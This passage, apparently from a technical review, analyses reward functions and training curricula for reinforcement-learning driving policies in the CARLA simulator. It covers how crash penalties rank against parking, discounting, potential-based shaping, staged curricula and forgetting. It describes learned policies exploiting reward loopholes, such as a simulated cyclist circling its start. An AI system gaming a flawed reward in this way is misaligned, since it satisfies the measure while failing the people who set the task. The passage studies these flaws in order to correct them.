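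| Loopholes | Bad learned behaviour that raises the return | A racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that do not affect the reward | Passengers' comfort |
| Redundant attributes | One outcome counted twice | A collision penalty plus a charge for repairs |
| Trial-and-error design | Changing the reward until the algorithm learns something satisfactory | All 8 teams that described their process |
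| Incomplete description | No mention of the discount factor, time step or end conditions | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

The papers that used shaping rewarded habits such as steering straight, overtaking or staying in lane, which usually but not always go with good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues closely studied ten papers, including eight of these, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the reward for the desired outcome. Only three reported the return their policies earned. Without the return, a reader can't tell whether a policy crashed often because it had learned badly or because the reward function penalized crashes too little.

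The objection to tuning a reward by trial and error is that the result suits the algorithm and training length used during tuning. Jaeger and colleagues' mini-batch experiment supports this objection, since the Roach reward came out ahead at one mini-batch size and far behind at another. Knox and colleagues accept tuning when it applies only to a separate shaping reward, or when a trained policy's behaviour changes the designer's mind about what good driving is.

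### A crash halfway or a parked car

Knox and colleagues tested whether reward functions rank outcomes as people would. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The researchers could estimate undiscounted returns for both cars under nine of the ten reward functions, usually assuming a 1 km trip when the paper presenting the function gave no length.

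Only two reward functions rank parking first. Isele and colleagues wrote one for crossing junctions with blocked views, and the other comes from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. The table compares these with those of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, of Toromanoff and colleagues, and of Wang and colleagues, who in 2020 trained a policy to choose manoeuvres for a separate motion planner.

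| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Wang and colleagues | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(Knox and colleagues print −516 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but the reward formula gives −2,342, which is also the value that fits their later result.)

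The rewards fail for different reasons. Under the reward of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 500 m of progress earns 500 points and the crash loses almost none. Knox and colleagues assumed that collision damage ranges from 0 to 1, which makes the penalty at most 0.00002 points. The simulator may have used other units, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues mention a large negative reward for hitting a pedestrian, but the damage would have to reach 25 million to cancel the progress. Under the reward of Wang and colleagues, crashing scores higher than staying parked because a parked car loses points for falling short of its target speed until time runs out.

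Counting one of the seven failures is perhaps unfair, because Jaritz and colleagues trained their car for a racing video game. Excluding it leaves six failures out of eight.

Neither Anzalone and colleagues nor Jaeger and colleagues report this test, but it is easy to apply to their published formulas. In the reward of Anzalone and colleagues, a parked car earns zero because the reward is proportional to speed. If a car averaged 5 points a step and crashed halfway through an episode, after about 256 steps, the unstated collision penalty would have to exceed 1,280 points for parking to score higher than crashing. If returns were close to a million, which the value function allowed for, the penalty would have to be about half a million.

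CaRL's reward is flawed because it can score a crash higher than staying parked. A crash halfway through the route earns 50 points for route completion minus a terminal penalty of 1, for a total of 49. A parked car earns 0 because being blocked ends the episode without a penalty. On a 1 km route, crashing scores higher than parking once the car has driven more than 10 m.

A capable policy still has a strong incentive to avoid crashing, because finishing the route earns 100 points. But this incentive fails if the car is stuck halfway along the route behind an obstacle that will never move. Waiting earns nothing more, while squeezing past earns another 50 points if it works and loses 1 if it ends in a crash. Squeezing past therefore has the higher expected return whenever its chance of success is above 1 in 51. With CaRL's discount factor and a speed of 10 m/s after passing the obstacle, the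 threshold rises to about 1 in 11, but it would still be reckless to try at those odds.

The nuPlan version of the reward passes the test because of its survival bonus. A car that stands still without incident collects the 60 bonus points, while one that crashes halfway gets about 50. But driving earns more on average than standing still until about four in five scenes end in a crash.

### How many kilometres per crash

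A reward function that ranks parking above a guaranteed crash meets only a very low standard. A stricter check is to find the crash rate beyond which the reward function favors parking over driving. Knox and colleagues call this rate the indifference point.

Suppose a successful trip of *D* kilometres earns *R*, a crash halfway earns *R*/2 minus a penalty *P*, and parking earns zero. If the car completes *n* trips for every crash, driving and parking earn the same when

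*nR* + *R*/2 − *P* = 0, so *P* = (*n* + ½)*R*

The car covers *n* full trips and one half trip per crash, so the distance between crashes is *K* = (*n* + ½)*D*. Substituting this gives

*P* = *R* × *K*/*D*

The penalty therefore has to cancel all the reward that the car earns in *K* kilometres.

Knox and colleagues use a more general form, because parking doesn't always earn zero. They look for the probability *p* of success at which

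return when parked = *p* × return for success + (1 − *p*) × return for a crash

Under the reward of Isele and colleagues, driving and parking earn the same when −1 = 0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of trips that succeed and the rest end in a crash. This gives *p* ≈ 0.835, or about five successes per crash. Each crossing is about 20 m long, so driving earns more than parking for any car that covers more than 110 m between crashes. For LeTS-Drive, the strictest of the nine rewards, the distance is about 1 km. The seven rewards that rank a crash above parking have no break-even point, since even a car that crashed on every trip would earn more than a parked one.

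For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between crashes reported to the police. They put the LeTS-Drive crash rate at 2,000 times that of a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, which implies roughly 2,000 km between crashes for the drunk teenager. They assumed that drinking multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober driver of that age would travel roughly 75,000 km between crashes. The crash rates for human drivers date from 2014–15 and exclude unreported minor bumps, whereas a simulator may count every contact. Neither limitation comes close to explaining a 2,000-fold gap.

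The reward function of Dosovitskiy and colleagues gives about 1,000 points per kilometre. Its collision penalty would have to be 75 million points to hold a policy to a sober teenager's standard of 75,000 km per collision. CaRL gives 100 points for a 1 km route, so its penalty would have to rise from 1 point to 7.5 million points for the same standard. Even a drunk teenager's standard would require CaRL's penalty to be 200,000 points.

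### Why designers keep the penalty small

The practical reason for leniency is the one behind CaRL's small terminal penalty: a heavy penalty can teach an unskilled policy to stand still.

The penalty formula also gives the largest penalty at which a policy of a given skill still scores higher by driving than by standing still. In the training town, the policy of Dosovitskiy and colleagues drove 0.58 km between collisions with vehicles. At 1,000 points per kilometre, it would have scored higher by standing still if the penalty had been above about 580 points.

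Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward describes the task, so it should not depend on how well the current policy drives. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or gradually raising the collision penalty during training until it reaches its true value. The lower penalty early in training is a temporary form of shaping, and it no longer affects which policy is best once the penalty reaches that value. The collision penalty in *CuRLA*'s curriculum is a related idea. *CORAL* (2026) also combines a curriculum with changes to the reward, for a car that navigates by lidar.

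Even if the penalty is raised gradually, a safe policy will crash too rarely to give PPO many examples to learn from. A policy as safe as the sober teenager would crash about once every 75,000 km, which is 90 million steps at 30 km/h and ten steps a second. It would therefore crash only about three times in the 300 million steps of CaRL's training, and each crash would subtract millions of points. It may be more practical to train with a moderate penalty and a large share of dangerous situations, then judge the finished policy by the strict reward.

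### Crashes in the distant future

The calculations so far ignore discounting. Knox and colleagues left it out because they regard it as an aid to learning rather than part of the task, but nearly all the papers they studied used it. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a crash 30 seconds ahead is 300 steps away and counts for 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of its full penalty.

The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of the time step. With a factor of 0.99, a crash 30 seconds ahead kept 47% of its weight in Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), where the policy acted every 0.4 seconds, but only about 0.01% in the racing game of Jaritz and colleagues, which had 30 steps a second. *D'BEAST* (2026), which trains a policy on a 232 m loop in CARLA, uses 0.98 per 0.2-second step, which leaves about 5%. If a paper gives the discount factor without the time step, readers can't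 calculate this weight, which is one reason for the check on incomplete descriptions.

Discounting does little harm when the car can still avoid a crash at the last moment, because by then the penalty counts almost in full. It matters for decisions with delayed consequences, such as whether to set off in a snowstorm. For example, a car trained with CaRL's reward might drive at 10 m/s on a 1 km route and crash after 50 seconds. Without discounting, a penalty of 50 points would make this drive worth no more than parking. With discounting, the drive is worth about 9.9 points at the start, before the penalty, and the penalty counts for only 0.66% of its size, so it would have to be about 1,500 points to cancel that out.

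### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Some shaping is provably harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance without changing which policies are best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, and adds this reward at each step:

*F* = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The theorem says that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of *T* steps:

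*F*₀ + γ*F*₁ + γ²*F*₂ + … = γ^*T* Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

Every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(first state) remains, which is the same whatever the car does. The shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank.

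Suppose a car drives a 1 km route with no discounting, and the true reward is 1,000 points for arriving and a penalty for crashing. The shaping potential is the number of metres of the route the car has covered, and it falls to zero when the episode ends. The car gains a point for each metre forward and loses one for each metre back. If it crashes at 500 m, the final step removes the 500 points of shaping it has collected, leaving only the crash penalty. An ordinary progress reward also gives a point per metre, but the car keeps the 500 points after crashing, which is why so many rewards rank a crash partway along the route above staying parked.

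Shaping without this symmetry can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. With a potential, the shaping rewards over each circle would have added up to zero.

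Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, only this form is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A good potential estimates the return that the best policy would earn from each state, because the shaping then immediately gives the policy most of the information it would otherwise have to learn from distant rewards. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that the shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the algorithm's initial estimates of how good each action is, which experience can later correct.

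Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is optimal, so it cannot enforce a rule. The pavement term of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has nearly this form, because the car regains its lost points when it leaves the pavement. The term can therefore guide learning with little risk of harm, but it can hardly enforce a ban on driving there. To keep the car off the pavement, the designer should put the penalty in the true reward and apply it for as long as the car is there.

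### Ranking rules instead of weighting them

When a reward function is a weighted sum of objectives, enough small gains can always outweigh the penalty for a crash. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) discusses two ways to rank objectives instead of summing them.

A policy that uses a lexicographic order compares actions on the most important objective first and uses the next objective only to choose among those that are good enough. Li and Czarnecki built such a policy for driving, with four ranked goals: correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort. Each goal had a threshold for what counted as good enough. According to Anzalone and colleagues, the policy committed very few infractions in a simulation of intersecting roads with random traffic. Its reward still included shaping, even though the goals were ranked. Knox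 and colleagues count Li and Czarnecki's paper among the 13 because the reward penalised the car for hesitating at a stop sign when it had the right of way.

Abouelazm and colleagues object that a strict ranking cannot treat two goals as equally important and that someone still has to set the thresholds by hand. Every drive carries some risk of a collision, so a strict ranking with safety at the top would always favour staying parked. A threshold avoids this by treating all risks below a certain level as equal, but setting that level again requires deciding how much risk to tolerate, which amounts to choosing how many kilometres the car should drive per crash.

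A rulebook, proposed by Censi and colleagues, needs no thresholds. It is a set of rules with an order of priority, which engineers can draw as a graph. A planner checks which rules each possible path would break and looks for the path with the least serious violations. Suppose avoiding collisions ranks above keeping out of the oncoming lane, which ranks above comfort. If a child runs into the road and the oncoming lane is empty, the car should brake hard and swerve, even if that is uncomfortable. Engineers have used small rulebooks successfully in planning software. But PPO maximises a single number, so a designer must turn the ranking into a reward before training with a rulebook. Abouelazm and colleagues leave this to future research.

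Knox and colleagues propose keeping the reward as a sum but expressing every term in money, so that the weights no longer depend on the designer's intuition. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth $1 to everyone concerned, the penalty formula would give a break-even point of one death per 11.6 million km. People could at least openly debate this figure, which is hard to do with a weight of 0.00002.

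### Practice since 2021

Reward design has improved in some ways, but not in how rewards treat crashes. In the review by Abouelazm and colleagues, 13 papers add up their reward terms, nine use weights set by hand, and one uses a lexicographic order. Nine leave out comfort. Many of these papers appeared before 2021, so they provide little evidence of the checks' influence. Abouelazm and colleagues found no other method for validating rewards, and they consider the checks impractical to do by hand in complex traffic, especially the search for loopholes. They suggest using software that generates dangerous situations automatically. A year later, Delavari and colleagues still listed sparse rewards and safety guarantees among the open problems.

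Recent papers tend to describe their set-ups more fully. *D'BEAST* gives its time step, discount factor and episode limits along with its reward, a sum of the familiar type. The car earns a point per metre and 50 for reaching the goal, and loses 0.1 per decision, plus another 0.4 if it is standing still unnecessarily. A perfect lap earns less than 300 points, while a car that stayed parked for all 600 decisions of the full task would lose 300. The collision penalty would therefore have to exceed about 400 for parking to score higher than crashing halfway.

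Jaeger and colleagues made the most deliberate attempt to fix the reward. They published every threshold, removed most of the shaping and explained the principles behind the design. Their reward still gives a crash a higher score than staying parked, as does the benchmark they designed it to match. Under the CARLA rules, a car that never sets off has a driving score of 0, while one that completes half its route, hits another vehicle and stops scores 30 under version 2.0 and about 29 under version 2.1, ignoring other penalties.

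## Setting the stages by hand: start locations, weather and traffic

A policy can learn from a reward function only in situations that the car gets into during training. If the car never reaches a roundabout, a penalty for crashing there has no effect. The designer decides which situations come up by setting the start location, weather and amount of traffic for each episode. In a hand-made curriculum, the designer plans before training how these settings will change from stage to stage.

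### Why start locations matter

An untrained policy does not get far. If it tends to leave the road within 20 m, it will almost never reach a junction 200 m from its starting point. PPO learns only from recently collected driving, so the policy cannot improve at the junction until it can drive that far. Starting some episodes at the junction gives it practice there straight away.

PPO belongs to the family of policy-gradient methods, which estimate how a small change to the network would change the return. Each state counts in this estimate in proportion to how often the current policy visits it, so unvisited states count for nothing. Agarwal and colleagues, in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), express the resulting difficulty as a distribution mismatch coefficient:

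mismatch = largest value, over all states, of (share of a good policy's time spent in the state) / (share of training episodes that start in the state)

For example, suppose all roundabouts count as a single state and a good policy would spend 2% of its time there. The ratio is 1 if 2% of training episodes start at a roundabout, 20 if only 0.1% do, and infinite if none do.

When training has almost stopped making progress, the policy may still fall short of the best one, and the theoretical limit on this shortfall grows in proportion to the coefficient. Start locations matter so much because they are the only visits that do not depend on the policy. For example, a policy that always turns off before the roundabout will never reach it on its own.

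*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) cites Kakade and Langford's 2002 work as an early example of such results. It also notes that the coefficient is finite only if the starts cover every state the good policy visits. Spreading the starts evenly over all states keeps the coefficient no higher than the number of states, but driving has an enormous number of states.

These guarantees are worst-case limits, so poor coverage does not always produce a poor policy. A car that already drives well will reach many places where no episode started. But the theory suggests that a curriculum with only a few easy starts should add more starts before training ends.

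### Five stages in one town

Anzalone and colleagues trained their policy in Town 3, one of CARLA's most varied towns, and made the task harder in five stages.

| Stage | Start locations | Pedestrians | Vehicles | Weather | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | None | None | Not varied | No |
| 2 | 50 | Up to 50 | None | Not varied | No |
| 3 | Anywhere | 50 | 50 | Seven presets | No |
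| 4 | Anywhere | 50 | 50 | Seven presets | Yes |
| 5 | Anywhere | 200 | 100 | Seven presets | Yes |

The seven weather presets combine noon or sunset light with clear, cloudy, wet or lightly rainy conditions. From stage 4, the training software also distorted colours, blurred the images, added noise and blanked out patches. This technique, called data augmentation, is meant to stop the network from relying on the exact look of one town. Anzalone and colleagues did not flip or rotate images, because that would have changed the driving scene.

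Each stage lasted 500 episodes of 512 steps, which is 256,000 steps per stage and 1.28 million across all five. The slides for *Reinforced Curriculum Learning for Autonomous Urban Driving in CARLA* (Anzalone, Barra and Nappi, 2021) give 1.28 million steps per stage, which doesn't match the episode count. The car started from each location about 50 times on average in stage 1 and about ten times in stage 2. It met dense traffic only in the final fifth of training. The whole curriculum used less than half a percent of the samples that Jaeger and colleagues later used for CaRL.

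### Results with and without the stages

To test the curriculum, Anzalone and colleagues trained the same network without stages. They ran the agents in eight towns, at three levels of traffic, in the seven familiar weather presets and six new ones, some with heavier rain. They also tested an untrained network with fixed random weights, which is a slightly stronger baseline than choosing actions at random because its actions depend on its observations.

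The conference poster *Reinforced Curriculum Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Anzalone, Barra and Nappi, reports two sets of results but labels only the curriculum agent's. The other set is presumably from the agent trained without stages.

| Measure | With curriculum | Without curriculum (presumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate, all towns | 64% | 63% |
| Collision rate, training town | 88% | 70% |
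| Average speed | 8.5 km/h | 8.65 km/h |
| Total reward | 2,025 | 1,944 |
| Distance to waypoint | 2.98 m | 3.08 m |

The curriculum agent earned 4% more reward but collided about as often. Its collision rate was lower in three of the seven towns that the poster lists separately and higher in the other four. In the training town, where it should have had the greatest advantage, its collision rate was 18 points higher. It stayed closer to its waypoints in six of the seven towns, which probably accounts for much of the extra reward, because the reward rises steeply near a waypoint. The stages may have helped the car follow its route, but they don't appear to have helped it avoid obstacles.

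Anzalone and colleagues describe the staged training as competitive with or better than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the policy's behaviour as consistent across towns. The poster's figures give little support for "better", particularly without repeated training runs to show how much the results vary by chance. The policy's speed was fairly consistent, staying between about 7.6 and 9.6 km/h in the listed towns, but its collision rate ranged from 33% in Town 6 to 88% in Town 3.

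They admit that the policy coordinated throttle and brake poorly, struggled to recognise obstacles, and was not yet competitive with the leading methods of the time, CIRL, CAL and CILRS. CILRS copied recorded driving, CAL learned from labelled images, and CIRL started with imitation and then improved its policy by reinforcement learning.

The experiment only compares training with all of the stages to training with none, so it cannot show which part of the curriculum made a difference. Between stages 2 and 3, for example, the start locations, weather and traffic all changed at once. The paper also doesn't specify the conditions in which the agent without stages trained. If it drove in dense traffic throughout, it had five times as much practice in those conditions as the curriculum agent, which could explain why the two agents avoided collisions about equally well.

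Separating the effects of the four changes (starts, weather, traffic and augmentation) would take at least four more training runs, each leaving out one change. Testing every combination would take 16 runs, or 80 with five repeats of each. Ozturk, Gunel and colleagues (2021) studied curricula over road complexity and weather more systematically in *Investigating Value of Curriculum Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*. They found that curricula significantly improved performance and reduced the experience needed in complex driving tasks, but different curricula brought different benefits. Other researchers have limited the task instead. For example, Gutiérrez-Moreno, Barea and colleagues used a curriculum only for handling junctions in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Driving at Intersections in CARLA Simulator*.

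### Adding traffic and a collision penalty partway through

*CuRLA* comes closer to isolating one change. Uppuluri and colleagues trained three agents for 3,500 episodes on a lap of Town 7, a road without exits:

- CuRLA drove on an empty road for 1,500 episodes, after which traffic and a collision penalty appeared together.
- One-Fold CL had traffic from the beginning, and the collision penalty appeared after 1,500 episodes.
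- The Self-Centering Agent, from an earlier master's thesis, had traffic but no curriculum, no collision penalty and a different reward for speed.

The difference between CuRLA and One-Fold CL therefore shows the effect of delaying traffic.

| Agent | Laps, training | Laps, evaluation | Speed, training | Speed, evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuRLA | 1.5 | 0.3 | 22 km/h | 6 km/h |
| One-Fold CL | 1.25 | 0.25 | 20 km/h | 5 km/h |
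| Self-Centering Agent | 1.5 | 0.3 | 14 km/h | 4 km/h |

Delaying the traffic increased the distance by about a fifth and the speed by 1 or 2 km/h. Part of CuRLA's advantage in training may come from its 1,500 episodes on an empty road. One-Fold CL already had most of the gain in speed over the Self-Centering Agent, so the gain probably came from the new speed reward. The old reward was the same at every speed from 15 to 60 km/h, so it did not encourage driving faster than 15 km/h. The new one was meant to increase as the speed approached 60 km/h.

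The evaluation figures probably understate how well the final policies drove. Uppuluri and colleagues read them from curves smoothed with a factor of 0.999, which normally means that each plotted value is 99.9% of the previous plotted value plus 0.1% of the new result. They evaluated the agents every ten episodes, or about 350 times. If the true value is steady, such a curve moves only 30% of the way from its starting value to the true value in 350 results. The reported evaluation speeds are 25% to 29% of the training speeds, so smoothing alone could account for most of the gap, unless the plotting software corrected for this lag.

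Uppuluri and colleagues report distance and speed but no collision rate, although avoiding collisions was the purpose of the penalty. The penalty was also mild:

penalty = −log₁₀(collision intensity), limited to between −1 and 0

The rest of the reward is at most 1 per step, so even the most violent impact cancels only one step of perfect driving. A collision ends the episode only if it leaves the car nearly stationary for five seconds. Without collision counts, we can't tell whether introducing the penalty late made the car safer.

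### Lengthening the route and changing the reward together

Saleem and Kim's *CORAL* bases its curriculum on route length instead of traffic. As the routes get longer, the reward puts less weight on making progress and more on following the route and obeying traffic lights.

| Stage | Route length | Training steps | Progress | Route following | Speed control | Smoothness | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
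| 0 | 10–20 m | 60,000 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 20–40 m | 90,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 40–70 m | 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 70–100 m | 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 100–150 m | 150,000 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Saleem and Kim call the speed-control term "safety", but it mainly rewards the car for keeping to a target speed that is lower in bends. They handle collisions separately. Their curriculum also becomes stricter. The time the car can spend on the pavement before an episode ends falls from 2.25 seconds in stage 1 to 0.7 seconds in stage 4. The longer limit gives the agent time early in training to steer back onto the road and learn from the recovery.

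To find out whether both schedules were necessary, Saleem and Kim trained four policies. To switch off a schedule, they held its settings at their stage 4 values from the start. They tested each final policy on the same 100 routes of 100 to 150 m in the training town.

| Reward schedule | Route schedule | Reached the goal | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 99% | 96.4% |
| On | Off | 90% | 90.2% |
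| Off | On | 72% | 89.8% |
| Off | Off | 55% | 87.1% |

Changing the reward weights raised success more than the route schedule did. It added 27 points when the route schedule was on and 35 when it was off, while the route schedule added 9 points with the reward schedule on and 17 with it off. Each gain was smaller when the other schedule was on, partly because success cannot exceed 100%. The two schedules together raised route completion by 9.3 points, more than the sum of their separate effects (3.1 and 2.7).

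Even the policy without either schedule usually completed most of the route. A drive counts as successful if it gets within 3 m of the goal, which is about 98% completion on a 125 m route. Since this policy averaged 87.1% completion, its failed drives must have covered roughly three quarters of the route on average.

This policy trained on long routes for all 500,000 steps, while the full curriculum used them only for the last 150,000, so lack of practice on them does not explain its failures. However, the policy may still have been improving when training stopped. Each result also comes from a single training run, and a different random seed could change it considerably. In Jaeger and colleagues' mini-batch experiment, driving scores from the same set-up had standard deviations of up to 11 points. A 44-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the 9-point gain from the route schedule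 could be.

The route schedule covers both route length and the shrinking tolerance for mistakes, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The comparison with other methods doesn't test the curriculum, because all three policies had the same schedule of route lengths. On the longest routes, CORAL reached the goal in all 20 episodes recorded during training, while a policy based on CuRLA succeeded in 10% and another PPO policy in 5%. The other two policies' rewards measured the car's position relative to its current lane, not the planned route, which gave them much less incentive to take the correct turn.

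CORAL's biggest limitation is that its streets have no other vehicles or pedestrians. The car can only hit fixed objects, so the results don't show how the curriculum would work in traffic. When Saleem and Kim removed the lidar input and trained again, the policy still reached the goal in 98% of episodes. They conclude that a car could complete these routes without detecting any obstacles. In seven new towns, the full policy succeeded in 68% to 98% of episodes, and in the worst town it collided in 25%.

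### Rewards that change with the stage

Changing the reward during training also changes the relative weight of mistakes. CORAL's bonus for reaching the goal grows with both route length and stage, from 75 points on a 15 m route in stage 0 to 1,300 on a 125 m route in stage 4. The collision penalty stays at 60 points, so it falls from 80% of the bonus to less than 5%. A car that crashes also loses the bonus, so the total deterrent still increases. However, a car that drives perfectly along a straight road in stage 4 earns about 2.6 points a step, so it makes up for the penalty itself in just over a second.

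The red-light penalty is even smaller, at 8 points, which the car earns in about three steps. This may help explain why the final policy ran 347 of the 986 red lights it encountered across eight towns. It had improved during training, from 15 violations in 21 encounters in stage 2 to 14 in 30 in stage 4. Saleem and Kim describe traffic-light compliance as the policy's weakest behaviour.

A change of weights also makes PPO's value function temporarily wrong. Under CORAL's formula, a car driving perfectly along a straight road at 4 m/s earns 1.37 points a step in stage 0 and 1.71 in stage 1. Until the value function adjusts, most actions, even mediocre ones, seem better than expected. Saleem and Kim rescale the rewards during training, which should reduce this problem. Because of the jump, the reward curve can also rise without the car driving any better, so designers need measures whose definitions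 stay the same across stages, such as success and collision rates.

Designers also use reward changes in much larger training runs. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) describes a privileged planner that trains with PPO and then serves as a teacher for other policies. The smaller of its two versions goes through these stages:

| Stage | Change | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Basic driving | Episodes of 128 steps, collision weight 2, no comfort term | 300 million |
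| Comfort | Comfort term added | 200 million |
| Collisions | Collision weight raised to 4 | 200 million |
| Long episodes | Episodes lengthened to 1,280 steps | 200 million |
| Mixed maps | nuPlan maps added to CARLA maps | 200 million |

Doubling the collision penalty follows Knox and colleagues' suggestion to raise it once the policy can drive, although the increase is small compared with the millions of points in their calculations. The training took about an hour. The larger version trained for 7.9 billion steps in 11.4 hours, about 6,000 times as many steps as the whole curriculum of Anzalone and colleagues. At that speed, a designer can repeat the training without one of the stages to see whether that stage was needed.

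### When to move to the next stage

All of these curricula move to the next stage after a fixed amount of training. Saleem and Kim chose this rule because it makes the schedule identical in every run, which keeps comparisons fair. They acknowledge that it doesn't account for how quickly a policy learns. For example, the policy based on CuRLA succeeded in only 30% of episodes on routes of 40 to 70 m, but the schedule still moved it to longer routes, where its success rate fell to 20% and then 10%.

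The alternative is a gate, a test that the policy must pass before it starts the next stage. Irfan, Khatim and Arief use one in *D'BEAST*, where the car learns in six stages. At the end of each stage, it has to reach the goal from at least 16 of 20 slightly different starting positions. Their agent uses a table, which is much simpler than a neural network, to store an estimated return for each action in each of a limited number of situations. Each stage starts with the table from the previous one. A rule-based teacher also demonstrates driving in some episodes.

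| Stage | Training episodes | Gate, out of 20 | New starts, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 150 | 20 | 40 |
| Turn | 900 | 18 | 38 |
| Loop | 400 | 20 | 40 |
| Parked vehicle | 800 | 17 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 600 | 19 | 34 |
| Full task | 1,200 in the final phase | 17 | 33 |

The turn took six times as many episodes as the straight road. A schedule with stages of equal length would have wasted training on the straight road or ended training on the turn too early. The order of difficulty isn't obvious beforehand either. The complete loop has four turns but needed fewer episodes than the single turn before it, and the earlier practice on turns probably helped.

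Twenty test drives are a small sample, so a policy can pass the gate by luck. If it succeeds from 70% of possible starts, it has about a 24% chance of reaching the goal at least 16 times out of 20. If the designer retests it with new starts until it passes, it has about a 74% chance of passing within five attempts, even if it doesn't improve. A larger test, or a requirement to pass twice in a row, would reduce this risk. In *D'BEAST*, the results from new starts were close to the gate results in most stages, but success in the pedestrian stage fell from 95% to 85%.

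The *D'BEAST* gate measures only whether the car reaches the goal. A car that fails to yield to a pedestrian or clips the edge of its lane loses a point of reward but can still pass the gate if it avoids collisions and stays on the road. A designer who wants careful driving would have to include these events in the gate.

A gate can also stall training indefinitely if a stage is too hard, so each stage needs a maximum length or an easier stage to return to. With either rule, the designer still has to define the stages in advance. *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (Abouelazm, Weinstein et al., 2025) instead uses an algorithm to generate scenarios that suit the policy's current ability.

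### Forgetting earlier stages

A policy that passes a gate may later lose the skill it showed there. The same network parameters control the car in every situation, so updates that improve driving in dense traffic can make it worse on an empty road. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates catastrophic forgetting in parking tasks. Agents trained on four tasks in sequence, for 500,000 steps each, starting with perpendicular spaces and then spaces at a 25° angle. Training on the perpendicular spaces slightly improved angled parking before the agents had trained on it. But when training switched to the angled spaces, PPO's success at perpendicular parking fell sharply.

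Soft actor-critic kept its old skill for longer than PPO. It stores past experience in a replay buffer and keeps learning from it, whereas PPO discards each batch after use. The buffer held a million steps, so all the data from the first task stayed in it until the end of the second. Data from the third task then gradually replaced the old samples, and the agent kept its skill only while enough of them remained.

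Forgetting can also occur when each stage is a harder version of the last. In *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), networks trained on puzzles with more and more boxes got better at the hard puzzles but gradually worse at those with few boxes. Longer training without new stages may have a similar effect. *MindDrive* (2025), which presents an end-to-end driving model, found that two rounds of reinforcement learning in the simulator worked best. With further rounds, the driving score fell from 78.0 to 73.7 and the success rate from 55% to 45%. The paper attributes the decline to forgetting, caused by the model adapting too closely to its most recent experience.

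The standard remedy is rehearsal, which means mixing old examples with new ones. *Pseudorehearsal in value function approximation* (2017) explains that alternating between them would in theory solve the problem if the updates were small enough, but this slows learning and requires storing the old examples. In an experiment in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023), an agent learned to predict the behaviour of an object, which the researchers later removed. Its predictions stayed accurate when it kept its old data, but became much worse when the researchers emptied the replay buffer at the time of removal.

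PPO has no replay buffer, but a designer can still add rehearsal by keeping some simulators on the earlier conditions. For example, 20% of episodes in the dense-traffic stage might still take place on empty roads. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* similarly keeps three of every ten simulator processes on CARLA maps in its last stage and moves the other seven to nuPlan maps.

Some curricula rehearse earlier stages automatically because the later stages contain them. A 150 m route in CORAL still requires the car to drive the first 20 m, and the full task in *D'BEAST* combines the loop with the parked vehicle and the pedestrian. The curriculum of Anzalone and colleagues does this only partly. Its later stages keep the original start locations, but the car never drives on a completely empty road after stage 1, so the policy could forget how during the remaining 80% of training.

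A good policy may also forget how to avoid crashes because it so rarely comes close to crashing. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) suggests this as a reason its agent still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of steps. To counter this, the researchers saved the start states of failed episodes and began some later episodes from them. The agent became more cautious, but its average reward did not improve. Average reward may be a poor measure here, since avoiding a rare crash hardly changes it.

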